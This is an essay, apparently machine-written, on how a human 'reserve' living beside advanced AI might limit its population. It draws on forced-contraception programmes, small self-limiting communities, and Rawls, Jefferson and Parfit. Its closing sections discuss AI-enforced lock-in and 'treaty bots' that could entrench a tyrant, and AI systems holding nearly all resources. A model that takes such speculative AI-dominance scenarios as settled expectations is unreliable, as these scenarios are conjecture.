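Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen apologised in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, in September 2025. On 27 August 2026, the Danish parliament voted by 100 to 10 to pay 300,000 kroner, about $47,000, to each woman given a coil without consent. Women apply by describing what they remember. If 4,500 women claimed, the total would be 1.35 billion kroner, but some of the women have died. In a separate lawsuit, which should reach court in 2027, 143 women are seeking about the same amount each. *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* (Baker, 2026) reports that Inuit women in Canada hope their government will follow.

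Múte Egede, then Greenland's leader, called the campaign genocide in 2024, though slowing a people's growth is a different aim from destroying it.

### Sen's case for voluntary decline

Amartya Sen argued that coercion did not even lower fertility faster than voluntary means. His main evidence, which Rawls borrowed, is that fertility fell by 40 per cent in Kerala and 29 per cent in China over the same twelve years. A larger share of women could read in Kerala than in any Chinese province, and most women in Kerala had access to health care and contraception. Sen also noted that by the early 1990s girls in China were dying in infancy about twice as often as girls in Kerala, although the two places had started with similar death rates. In the large northern state of Uttar Pradesh, where India's drive had been harshest, women still had about five children each.

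Sen concluded that the decline in China's birth rate was "less related to compulsion and much more to reasoned family decisions". Goodkind objects that Kerala is unusually well educated, so comparing China with it makes China's programme look less effective than it was. China also let couples marry younger from 1980, which raised births for several years and makes Kerala look better by comparison. These are fair points about China in 1979, but the first depends on Sen's main claim, that educating women lowers birth rates.

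Kerala had been building schools since the nineteenth century, so its example does not show that a poor country can lower its fertility quickly by choice. This matters less for a reserve, because people living beside advanced AI would presumably have schools, medicine and contraception from the start, and most countries already have fertility below replacement.

### Who decided and who paid

| Programme | Who set the target | Who bore most of it | Could the people under it end it? |
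|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1980–2015 | Party leaders, advised by a missile scientist | Women, especially in the countryside | No |
| India, 1975–77 | A government with emergency powers | Poor men | Yes, once it held an election |
| Peru, 1996–2000 | The president and his ministers | Poor, rural and Indigenous women | Not directly |
| Greenland, 1960s–1991 | Danish officials | Inuit women and girls | Not until they ran their own hospitals |

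None of these programmes would pass the tests of need and consent for a fair limit on births, and all broke the rule against compulsory family planning that human rights bodies have since spelled out. India's ended quickly because the men it targeted could vote. Greenlanders could vote too, but they elected only 2 of the 179 members of the Danish parliament. Humans who shared a parliament with far more numerous digital minds would likewise be a small minority, so a vote would protect them only if they could also veto limits on their births.

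In China, the agency that enforced the birth limit also estimated fertility, and punishing parents for having children gave them a reason to hide those children. A reserve with a population limit would therefore need a census run by people who gain nothing from keeping the limit, with no penalties for being counted.

Repealing these rules could not reverse many of their effects. Sterilisation is often permanent. A girl who does not know she has a coil cannot ask a doctor to remove it. Danish compensation is arriving 35 to 66 years late, when most of the women are past childbearing age.

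Greenland's own authorities took over health care in 1992 and are now investigating whether doctors continued to fit contraceptive coils without women's consent after that. They have set aside 4.5 million kroner for compensation, enough for 15 payments at the rate Denmark pays.

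## How small bounded communities have limited their own numbers

Governments imposed all of those programmes on people who had little say in them. Some small communities with nowhere to expand have limited their own numbers without an outside power forcing them to. If they did this without too much hardship, the people of a reserve might be able to as well.

### Tikopia

Tikopia is a volcanic island of 4.6 square kilometres in the Solomon Islands. The anthropologist Raymond Firth lived there in 1928 and 1929 and counted 1,278 people, according to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia Island*. Family lines owned all the land. Islanders told Firth that they matched the size of their families to their orchards, because otherwise the children of large families would steal food and people would end up killing each other.

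The main check on Tikopia's population was on marriage. Heads of families told younger sons to stay single so that the land would not have to feed several brothers' children. Single people could have lovers but were not expected to have children. Götmark's *Do three Pacific islands provide lessons for achieving a sustainable human population?* also lists withdrawal, abortion, infanticide, suicide and banishment. A father decided whether a newborn lived. Young men also set out on canoe voyages from which many never returned. Firth's encyclopedia entry *Tikopia* adds that, by the islanders' traditions, struggles over land ended in the slaughter or expulsion of whole groups. Tikopia had no outside enforcer, but its fathers and chiefs had a great deal of power.

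The evidence that these customs limited Tikopia's population is weaker than some writers suggest. Götmark, who writes for a group that campaigns for smaller populations, thinks they kept the island at no more than about 1,200 people for hundreds of years. Takács-Sánta and Bódi treat Tikopia as proof that a society can avoid Hardin's tragedy of the commons. But Firth counted the islanders 22 years after the first mission teacher settled there, when about half of them were already Christian, so his count isn't evidence that the population was steady before the mission. Brewis argues in *Fertility and Analogy in Pacific Palaeodemography* that Pacific island populations kept rising and falling with cyclones, droughts and famines. On the atoll of Kapingamarangi, a famine in 1916–17 killed a fifth of the people. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year and lost a fifth of its members every 22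 years would look stable over the centuries without any limit on births.

The record is clearer after the missions arrived. Macdonald (2000), in *The Tikopia and "What Raymond Said"*, explains that missionaries largely stamped out affairs among the unmarried and encouraged lovers to marry, which removed the limit on marriages. The population rose from about 1,270 in 1929 to about 1,750 in 1952, or 1.4 per cent a year. Older checks such as abortion and infanticide continued, and the anthropologist James Spillius recorded them in *Charts of Births, Abortions, Infanticide, Pregnancies* (1953). A cyclone then brought famine, and people began to settle elsewhere in the Solomons. By about 1980 some 1,100 Tikopia lived on the island and 1,200 abroad. Their total had grown by about 80 per cent in fifty years, and emigration had absorbed all of the increase.

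That emigration depended on an employer. Unilever had decided to stop recruiting Tikopia for its plantations after earlier groups fell ill and worked badly. Spillius persuaded its managers to try again, and they offered flexible hours and land for gardens. If AI systems did most of the work, outsiders might have no reason to make such an offer to people in a crowded reserve.

The burden then fell on women. Macdonald, who lived on Tikopia in 1980, reports that so many young men had left that only one girl in three could expect to marry, and marriage was the only way for a woman to gain status. Single women took over men's work, such as climbing coconut trees, but did not gain men's standing. In her thesis, *Women of Tikopia*, she adds that married women were the most tightly controlled people on the island.

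### Törbel

The Swiss village of Törbel, in the canton of Valais, limited its numbers through property. The anthropologist Robert Netting's *Balancing on an Alp* (1981) describes the village using records that go back 350 years, according to Le News' *The Swiss commune that inspired a Nobel prize winning theory* (2016). Families owned their own fields, hay meadows and buildings, while the village held the high pasture, forest and water in common. Netting's *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976) explains this arrangement by the nature of each resource. Only citizens could use the common pasture and forest. Men inherited citizenship from their fathers, and until the twentieth century a man who moved away lost those rights.

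Couples needed land to marry, and children normally received theirs only when a parent died or retired. Netting's *Patterns of Marriage in a Swiss Alpine Village* covers the marriages of 885 men and 896 women between 1667 and 1974. On average, men married at about 31 and women at about 28, and 44 per cent of the men married only after their fathers had died. Villagers liked to tell of five brothers who drove mules for years and gave their pay to their father. All five married on the same day in 1921, aged between 29 and 39.

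The table gives Netting's averages for each family that stayed in the village. Emigrants include married and unmarried children, so the last column overlaps with the two before it.

| Parents married in | Children who reached 20 | Never married | Married | Left for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–99 | 2.84 | 0.58 | 2.26 | 0.28 |
| 1800–49 | 3.09 | 0.89 | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| 1850–99 | 3.22 | 1.07 | 2.16 | 0.92 |
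| 1900–49 | 4.46 | 1.33 | 3.13 | 2.38 |

For 150 years in Törbel, more children survived in each period, but the number who married hardly changed because more of them stayed single. Each generation of couples was then about a tenth larger than the last. After 1900, so many children survived that celibacy could no longer offset the increase, and more than half of those who reached adulthood left. Scholars dispute how much the Alps as a whole relied on emigration, and *The changing balance of population and resource* (2009) warns that many common ideas about it need major revision. In Törbel, the main limit on population seems to have been celibacy before 1900 and emigration afterwards.

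Some people in Törbel had much less choice about marriage than others, though nobody ordered them to stay single. Only men could vote in the village. Women who were the first of their siblings to marry did so at nearly 26 on average, and those who were fifth or later did so at 31. Netting thinks that families expected younger daughters to keep house for ageing parents.

### Villages in Tokugawa Japan

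The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, made villages keep yearly registers of their residents, mainly to show that nobody was Christian. The shogunate counted about 26 million commoners nationwide in 1721 and about 27 million in 1846.

In *Nakahara* (1977), the historian Thomas C. Smith studied the population registers of one Japanese village. Babies who died before the next count were never registered, so he looked for signs of infanticide in the order in which boys and girls appeared. Parents with more sons than daughters registered a girl next more often than chance would explain, and parents with more daughters were likewise more likely to register a boy. The pattern held among rich and poor farmers, in good years and bad. Smith concluded that parents were choosing the size and make-up of their families to suit their farms, and that hunger was not the main reason. The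 Japanese called infanticide of this kind *mabiki*, the word for thinning out seedlings.

Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013) traces infanticide in eastern Japan over almost three centuries. In parts of the region, eighteenth-century couples raised only two or three children and villages shrank. Local lords, who lived on what the villages produced, put up pictures that showed mothers who killed their infants as demons, and paid parents to raise more children. Attitudes slowly changed, and by 1925 women in the region were having almost six children each. Other historians give more weight to long breastfeeding, young people working away from home as servants, and high death rates in the cities.

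Each household tried to keep its own farm viable, and none of these villages decided how many people it should have. In eastern Japan, the combined result was fewer people than the rulers wanted and perhaps fewer than the land could feed. Outside pressure was for more births. As on Tikopia, the limit depended on what people thought was decent, and it broke down when new beliefs arrived, although in Japan this took several generations.

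### Hutterite colonies

Hutterites are a Christian group in North America who live in colonies that seldom exceed 150 people and own nearly everything in common. Parents bear little of the cost of raising a child, because the colony feeds and houses everyone. They had very large families, as Hardin's reasoning implies they would. The sociologists Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found in the 1950s that women who had married and were past childbearing age had borne more than ten children on average. The Hutterite population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, about 4.2 per cent a year.

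Hutterite colonies stayed small by splitting. When one grew too large, it bought land elsewhere, divided its families into two groups and sent one to the new site. At 4.2 per cent annual growth, a colony of 75 people reaches 150 in about 16 years. After ten rounds of splitting, one colony would have become 1,024, each needing its own land. Neighbours noticed the expansion, and the Canadian province of Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites in 1942. From 1947 to 1973, it restricted the size and location of new colonies.

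Hutterite fertility had fallen to around five children per woman by about 1990. Later marriage seems to have contributed, and birth control, which the church had long condemned, probably did too. Land had also become expensive. A colony that has to save for years to buy its next farm bears the cost of growth even when no single couple does, so splitting may eventually have limited births. Any such limit came only after a century of rapid growth, and a fixed reserve could not absorb that growth from many groups at once.

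### Ostrom's principles and Hardin's pasture

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom drew on Törbel and other cases to identify eight "design principles" that long-lasting shared resources tend to have in common.

| Principle | Where these communities met it | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | All four | |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Törbel's grazing rules, Tikopia's orchards | Hutterite growth fitted no fixed area |
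| People affected can help change the rules | Male citizens in Törbel | Women in all four, younger sons on Tikopia |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Törbel, Hutterite colonies | Japanese parents could hide a birth |
| Penalties that start small | Fines in Törbel | Banishment on Tikopia |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Village and colony meetings | Tikopian fights over land |
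| Outside authorities accept the community's right to organise | Törbel, for the most part | Tikopia under the missions, Hutterites in Alberta |
| Layers of organisation for larger systems | Hutterite colonies, through church conferences | Single villages hardly needed them |

Törbel's pasture, unlike Hardin's, was open only to citizens, and a rule of 1517 barred each citizen from sending more cows up to it than he could feed through the winter on his own hay. An official collected fines from rule-breakers and kept half the money. A farmer therefore gained nothing by breeding more cows than his hay could support. *Indigenous Peoples, Political Economists and the Tragedy of the Commons* objects that Hardin blurred the difference between communal property and a resource that anyone may use, and that he slid from bounded pastures to the oceans and the atmosphere. Hardin conceded part of this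 in the 1990s, saying he should have written about "unmanaged" commons.

Under the winter rule, a couple with six children could graze no more cows than a childless couple with the same meadows. The rule did not reward births, whereas equal shares per person would have. As a result, a large family's children had to split its hay meadows, marry someone with land, stay single or leave.

Ostrom's principles are about how people use a resource, and Törbel's written rules limited cows. Property and custom limited the number of people, and people discussed those limits much less. Only the Tikopians openly connected family size to the food supply. Ostrom's work is a good answer to Hardin's claim that users cannot govern a commons themselves. It is a weaker answer to his claim about breeding, since three of the four communities here sent many of their people elsewhere and the fourth, Tikopia, limited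 its numbers partly by killing infants.

### What contraception changes

Most of the suffering in these cases arose because people had no reliable way to have sex without having children. With contraception, Törbel could have grown as fast without the celibacy. If everyone had married and each couple had raised 2.16 children to adulthood, the number of couples would have risen 8 per cent per generation, as it did for parents who married in 1850–99. If couples could have supported themselves before they inherited, nobody would have had to wait for a father's death to marry or spend a lifetime in a brother's house.

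Even with contraception, a community that limits its numbers has to settle who will have fewer children. On Tikopia younger sons had fewer, and in Törbel people who inherited late did. This is hardly an issue where people already want two children or fewer, as they now do in much of the world. It remains one for groups that want large families and reject birth control, as the Hutterites long did and many of the Amish still do. Such a group inside a fixed reserve would have to change its beliefs, divide its share more thinly or obtain more from others.

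Nor would contraception have protected the Tikopian women of 1980, who remained single because the men had gone.

### From a village to billions

The communities Ostrom studied had between 50 and 15,000 members. Today's world population would fill about 550,000 communities of 15,000. Under her eighth principle, small groups are organized inside larger ones. She described irrigation systems that work this way, but none of them had to get half a million groups to agree on something as private as family size.

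People in a small community can see what their neighbours do and talk to them about it. On Tikopia, everyone knew whose orchard was too small. The world's 8.2 billion people are mostly strangers to one another, so a government, a church or a platform would have to apply that kind of social pressure, and the result would look much more like the programmes in China and India.

The better plan may be to apply Rawls's idea to small communities instead of nations, giving each a fixed portion of the reserve and letting its members decide about births. This works only if membership is closed, as it was in Törbel. If one of two equal communities doubles, its members will want to move to the other, where shares are now twice as large. Suppose the other community has 100 members with 10 units each. A newcomer who brings nothing lowers their shares to 9.90 units, and one who brings a 5-unit share from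 the doubled community lowers them to 9.95. Letting people take their share with them halves the neighbours' loss but does not remove it.

Closing a community's border protects its neighbours but traps its members, including a younger daughter who wants neither to marry nor to keep house for her parents. Women could leave Törbel, and more than 30 per cent of those who married did. A system of closed communities would be harsher than any of the four described here, because people in those had somewhere else to go, whether the sea, a city or another farm.

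## Whether one generation may bind later ones to a limit

When a village or a whole species agrees to limit its numbers, most of the people who will live under the rule cannot vote on it because they have not been born. In a large reserve, everyone who agrees to a limit might die centuries before it stops anyone from having a child. Philosophers have mostly discussed what generations owe one another as a question about saving.

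### What saving can and cannot do

In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks how much each generation must save for the next. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* explains that the main duty is to save enough capital to sustain just institutions. Poor societies save until they have enough, and generations after that need only maintain what they inherited. The principle also limits what a generation may do for its own poorest members. In Rawls's final wording, reprinted in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2015), inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, "consistent with the just savings principle".

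Rawls found it hard to explain why anyone would agree to save for later generations. He derives his principles by imagining people who choose them without knowing their place in society. These people all belong to one generation but do not know which. As Brandstedt (2016) explains in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, earlier generations have either saved or not, and later ones can do nothing in return, so self-interested choosers would save nothing. Rawls first answered that the choosers care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he instead required them to pick a principle that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

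The same test applies to population size. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units of resources and each generation is a tenth larger than the last. The first generation has 10 units per person, and the tenth after it has 3.9, which is less than a person needs to live. People who didn't know which of these generations they belonged to would not want the earlier ones to have followed that rule. Unless people's needs keep falling, any steady rate of growth eventually fails in the same way, so a rule can pass the test only if it lets the population level off. The test does not determine when this must happen. Rawls requires only that each generation leave enough to support just institutions, so a fall from 400,000 stars per person to 200,000 would not violate that duty.

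In an ordinary economy, saving can make up for growth in numbers. Let k be capital per head, y income per head, s the share of income that people save and n the population's growth rate. Ignoring wear and tear, k changes each year by

sy − nk

The first term is new capital, and the second is the capital needed to give newcomers as much as everyone else has. If capital per head equals three years' income, saving 3 per cent of income is enough to keep it constant while population grows 1 per cent a year.

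Saving adds nothing to a fixed reserve. If the population grows at a rate n, the reserve per head, r, changes by −nr each year, so at 1 per cent growth it halves every 69 years. People could save to buy more resources if other holders were willing to sell. If a unit cost 20 times the income it yields in a year, keeping up with 1 per cent growth would take a fifth of everyone's income.

If the others will not sell, a generation that wants to leave its successors as well off can limit its numbers or live on less. To live on less, it would need technology that cuts each person's needs by about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a person's use would fall from 10 kilowatts to the 100 watts that a human body uses in about 460 years. Only the generation that negotiates the reserve can also ask for more at the start, about 2.7 times as much for each century of 1 per cent growth.

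### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter from Paris dated 6 September 1789 (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*), Jefferson denied that one generation may bind another. He started from the claim that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it yields but do not own it outright. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that this idea was familiar at the time.

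Jefferson went on to calculate how long a law could last. Using a French table of deaths, he found that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead. He rounded the figure up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse within that time. He argued that if Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the rents of France, the French of 1789 would owe nothing, because their right to the soil came from nature, not from him.

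Jefferson also considered the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if majorities could always get their way. But the people cannot assemble themselves, he wrote, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. His argument applies with some force to birth limits. China kept its limit for years after fertility had fallen below 1.5, partly because the agency that enforced it had reasons to keep it.

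Jefferson's term depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 80 and the population were steady, half of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead in about 30 years. If everyone lived to 1,000, it would take about 490 years, and if nobody died, the law would never expire. Counting deaths would then be the wrong measure, because if the population grew at 1 per cent a year, the original adults would be a minority after about 69 years even though all of them were still alive.

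Jefferson's principle rules out a permanent limit on births, but it also raises a problem for unlimited births. He imagined generations of equal size. If one generation doubles its numbers, each of its successors gets half as much land, and they cannot undo this as they could repeal a law. He wrote that "one generation is to another as one independant nation to another". This comparison brings the question close to Rawls's two societies, except that the generation that grows passes the loss on to the next.

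### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison granted that the earth in its natural state belongs to the living. But he argued that the dead have improved it, and that whoever enjoys the improvements takes on the obligations that came with them. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He proposed that what later generations owe should not exceed what earlier ones did for them.

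Suppose the other holders offer humanity 1,000 units if its numbers never exceed 208, and 600 units with no limit. Under the first offer, each person has about 4.8 units when the population reaches the limit. Under the second, shares fall to the subsistence level of 4 once there are 150 people. On Madison's accounting, later generations inherit the larger reserve along with the limit, so as a group they are better off. But someone who wants five children loses far more from the limit than someone who wants none.

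Madison also warned that automatic expiry would make property worth less as each deadline approached, and that people would fight over what came next. The danger is much greater for a reserve, because if the whole agreement lapsed every 19 years, humans would have to bargain for the reserve again, probably from a weaker position. Under Jefferson's principle, newer AI systems could also say that a promise made by older ones did not bind them. Any expiry date should therefore apply to the limit and not to the reserve.

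Madison's own solution was tacit assent. He argued that people who live under a law without objecting have accepted it, and that without some such idea nobody born into a society would be bound by the majority's decisions. This is reasonable where objecting can change the law, but silence is poor evidence of agreement where it cannot.

Revolutionary France sided with Jefferson. Article 28 of the declaration of rights in the Convention nationale's *Acte constitutionnel* of June 1793 states that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Under Article 115, if a tenth of the local voters' assemblies in more than half of the departments asked for changes to the constitution, the legislature had to consult every assembly on whether to call a convention. The constitution never took effect because the government suspended it that October.

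### The case for a binding promise

Many legal texts bind later generations. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no clause on withdrawal, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN held that it could not unless every other party agreed. But these texts protect later people from their governments, while a permanent limit on births would protect a government's power over those people. The texts are better precedents for a permanent reserve or ban on forced sterilisation than for a limit on births.

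A better argument is that a weaker party may get more from a stronger one if it can make a promise the stronger one trusts. Suppose the other holders would give each human 10 units, but only if they knew the total could not grow forever. They could set a ceiling of 2,080 units, enough for 208 people, without limiting births. But if the population then reached 600, each person would have about 3.5 units, and the holders would have to let people starve or give more. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma. The kinder the holders are, the less anyone believes they will keep to the ceiling. A reliable limit on births would spare the holders that choice.

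This argument has little force while humans claim only a tiny part of all resources, so it is a better reason to agree to consider a limit once those claims are large than to start one now.

### Who can complain

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who is born, because they affect which couples meet and when they conceive. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed if the policy had been different. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. He called this the non-identity problem.

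A limit on births quickly changes who exists. Suppose every couple would have three children, but a rule stops them at two. Without the rule, a third of the first generation would be third children. By the third generation, only about 6 per cent of people would have no third child among themselves, their parents and their grandparents, since all seven must be first or second children and (2/3)⁷ is about 0.06. The other 94 per cent could not exist under the rule. Most people born under the rule would not have existed without it, because their parents would have had more people to choose from and would have met someone else.

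People who never exist because of the limit cannot complain about it. On the total view, their absence is still a loss if they would have had good lives, but it wrongs nobody in particular. People alive when the limit begins can complain, since it stops them from having children they want.

People born after a limit is adopted are the difficult case. Someone born in 2150 cannot say that the founders harmed her by adopting it, because without it she would probably never have been born. But if an official refuses her a second child in 2180, she can complain about the people who still enforce the limit, since lifting it that day would make her better off and she would still exist. Jefferson's remark that a law enforced past its time is "an act of force, and not of right" fits her situation well. The non-identity problem therefore excuses the people who adopt a limit much more than the people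 who continue to enforce it.

It also weakens the case for the limit. If a population grows until everyone is poor, those people would not have existed if growth had been restrained, so they cannot say their ancestors made them worse off either. Supporters of a limit therefore cannot simply claim to be protecting particular later people.

One response is that people can have a complaint without being worse off. A child born with only 3 units of food when people need 4 has a claim to enough food, but nobody can meet that claim, and whoever knowingly brought this about has done something wrong. This seems right for hunger, but the response is much weaker where growth only cuts each person's share from 400,000 stars to 200,000. It also gives some support to the other side, because people could complain on the same ground if officials are bound to violate their right to decide about having children.

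Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. A limit on births changes the number, so this principle does not apply, and he never found a general one that satisfied him. The total view gives an answer, but the answer depends on the size of the reserve.

An agreement among everyone who might ever live would not help because, as Brandstedt points out, each decision they made would remove some of the possible people from the group. He separates duties we owe to future people from duties we have regarding them, and argues that many of our own projects depend on others continuing them after we die. If so, people alive today may have a complaint against choices that cut those projects off. In a reserve, that complaint could count against both crowding and a strict limit that left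 a small language or religion with too few children to carry it on.

### Agreements enforceable for ages

Until recently, everyone in this debate could assume that no agreement lasts very long. Holden Karnofsky argued that this century may settle the very long-run future, partly because advanced AI could keep societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he counted that idea among the weakest parts of his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

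*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military power backed it. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds and teach their successors imperfectly. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places, correct errors and replace any system that strayed from the original. This works only if its builders can give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. A limit that lasted a million years would bind about 33,000 generations.

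Bostrom and Shulman discuss treaty bots, which are AIs built to enforce an agreement. They expect that copies of the same committed mind could protect minority rights or keep a tyrant in power. They think AI seems better suited to enforcing agreements than to reaching them. They also note that a treaty bot could handle terms that depend on judgement, such as "enough for a decent life", which ordinary contracts handle badly.

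A treaty bot would solve the problem of trust but remove most of the safeguards that made old agreements tolerable. The US Congress stopped breaking up Native American reservations in 1934, and China ended its one-child policy, because people could change their minds and act on it. Madison's argument that later generations tacitly assent to laws they leave in place does not apply to a limit that nobody can repeal.

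The agreement would also bind the two sides differently. The AI systems that made it could still exist in a thousand years, or could keep saved copies of themselves from the day they agreed, so they would be bound by their own promise. The humans subject to a limit by then would have inherited it, unless humans had also stopped dying. It therefore seems fair to hold the AI systems to a permanent reserve while letting humans reconsider their side at intervals, although the AI systems might ask for something in return.

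### Ways to keep a limit open

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after a set term | The limit ends | One lapse can overfill a small reserve |
| Renewal vote, with the limit kept unless a majority ends it | The limit continues | Older voters can outnumber those it affects |
| Revision on petition, as in France's 1793 constitution | The limit continues | Organising is hard if the enforcers control communication |
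| Right of exit | The limit continues for those who stay | The leavers' children did not choose to go |
| Limit tied to technology | The limit moves by formula | Whoever defines need controls the number |

An expiry date puts the burden of renewing a limit on those who want to keep it, as Jefferson wanted. This is safe when the reserve is far from full, but dangerous with 1,000 units and 208 people. If the limit lapsed for one generation and each couple had three children, the population would settle at about 312 even if every couple had two from then on, and each person would have 3.2 units. Near the subsistence level, it would be safer to keep the limit until a vote ends it.

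In a steady population where everyone lived to 1,000, adults under 50 would be only 3 per cent of the electorate. If most people had finished their families centuries earlier, those who might still have children could lose every vote on a limit. Requiring a separate majority among them would give them a veto, but it could also let them end a limit that protects everybody else.

A right of exit frees people from the limit and lets them take their share with them. If 10 of 200 people leave with 5 units each, the other 190 still have 5 each. But a couple who leave with 10 units and have six children can pass on only about 1.7 units to each. Letting those children return would give people a way around the limit, while refusing them would mean turning away hungry people for a choice their parents made. People who leave also need somewhere to go. If AI systems hold almost everything else, the right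 may be worth very little unless the agreement sets a place aside.

A limit can instead follow a formula. If output is 1,000 units, each person needs 4 units and the safety margin is one sixth, the limit is 208 people. Better technology that cuts the need to 2 units raises the limit to 416. If someone decides that a decent life takes 8 units, the limit drops to 104, and half of a population of 208 becomes surplus. The formula should therefore never apply to people already born, and humans should control the definition of need.

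The formula should also start early enough to take effect gradually. At 1 per cent growth, a population takes about 69 years to go from half of the reserve's capacity to all of it, but only about 22 years, less than a generation, to get there from four fifths. A formula that began to apply at half would give people two generations to adjust. If the reserve were as large as the Sun's output and each person used 10 kilowatts, today's population would take about 2,850 years to reach half its capacity, even growing steadily at 1 per cent a year. The generation that wrote the rule would never bear its burden, which is an argument for leaving the details to the people it will affect.

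If humans use a treaty bot, they could instruct it to enforce the reserve and the right to hold these votes, but not any particular limit. The bot would then stop the other holders from taking back the reserve and stop any human government from cancelling the vote on a limit.
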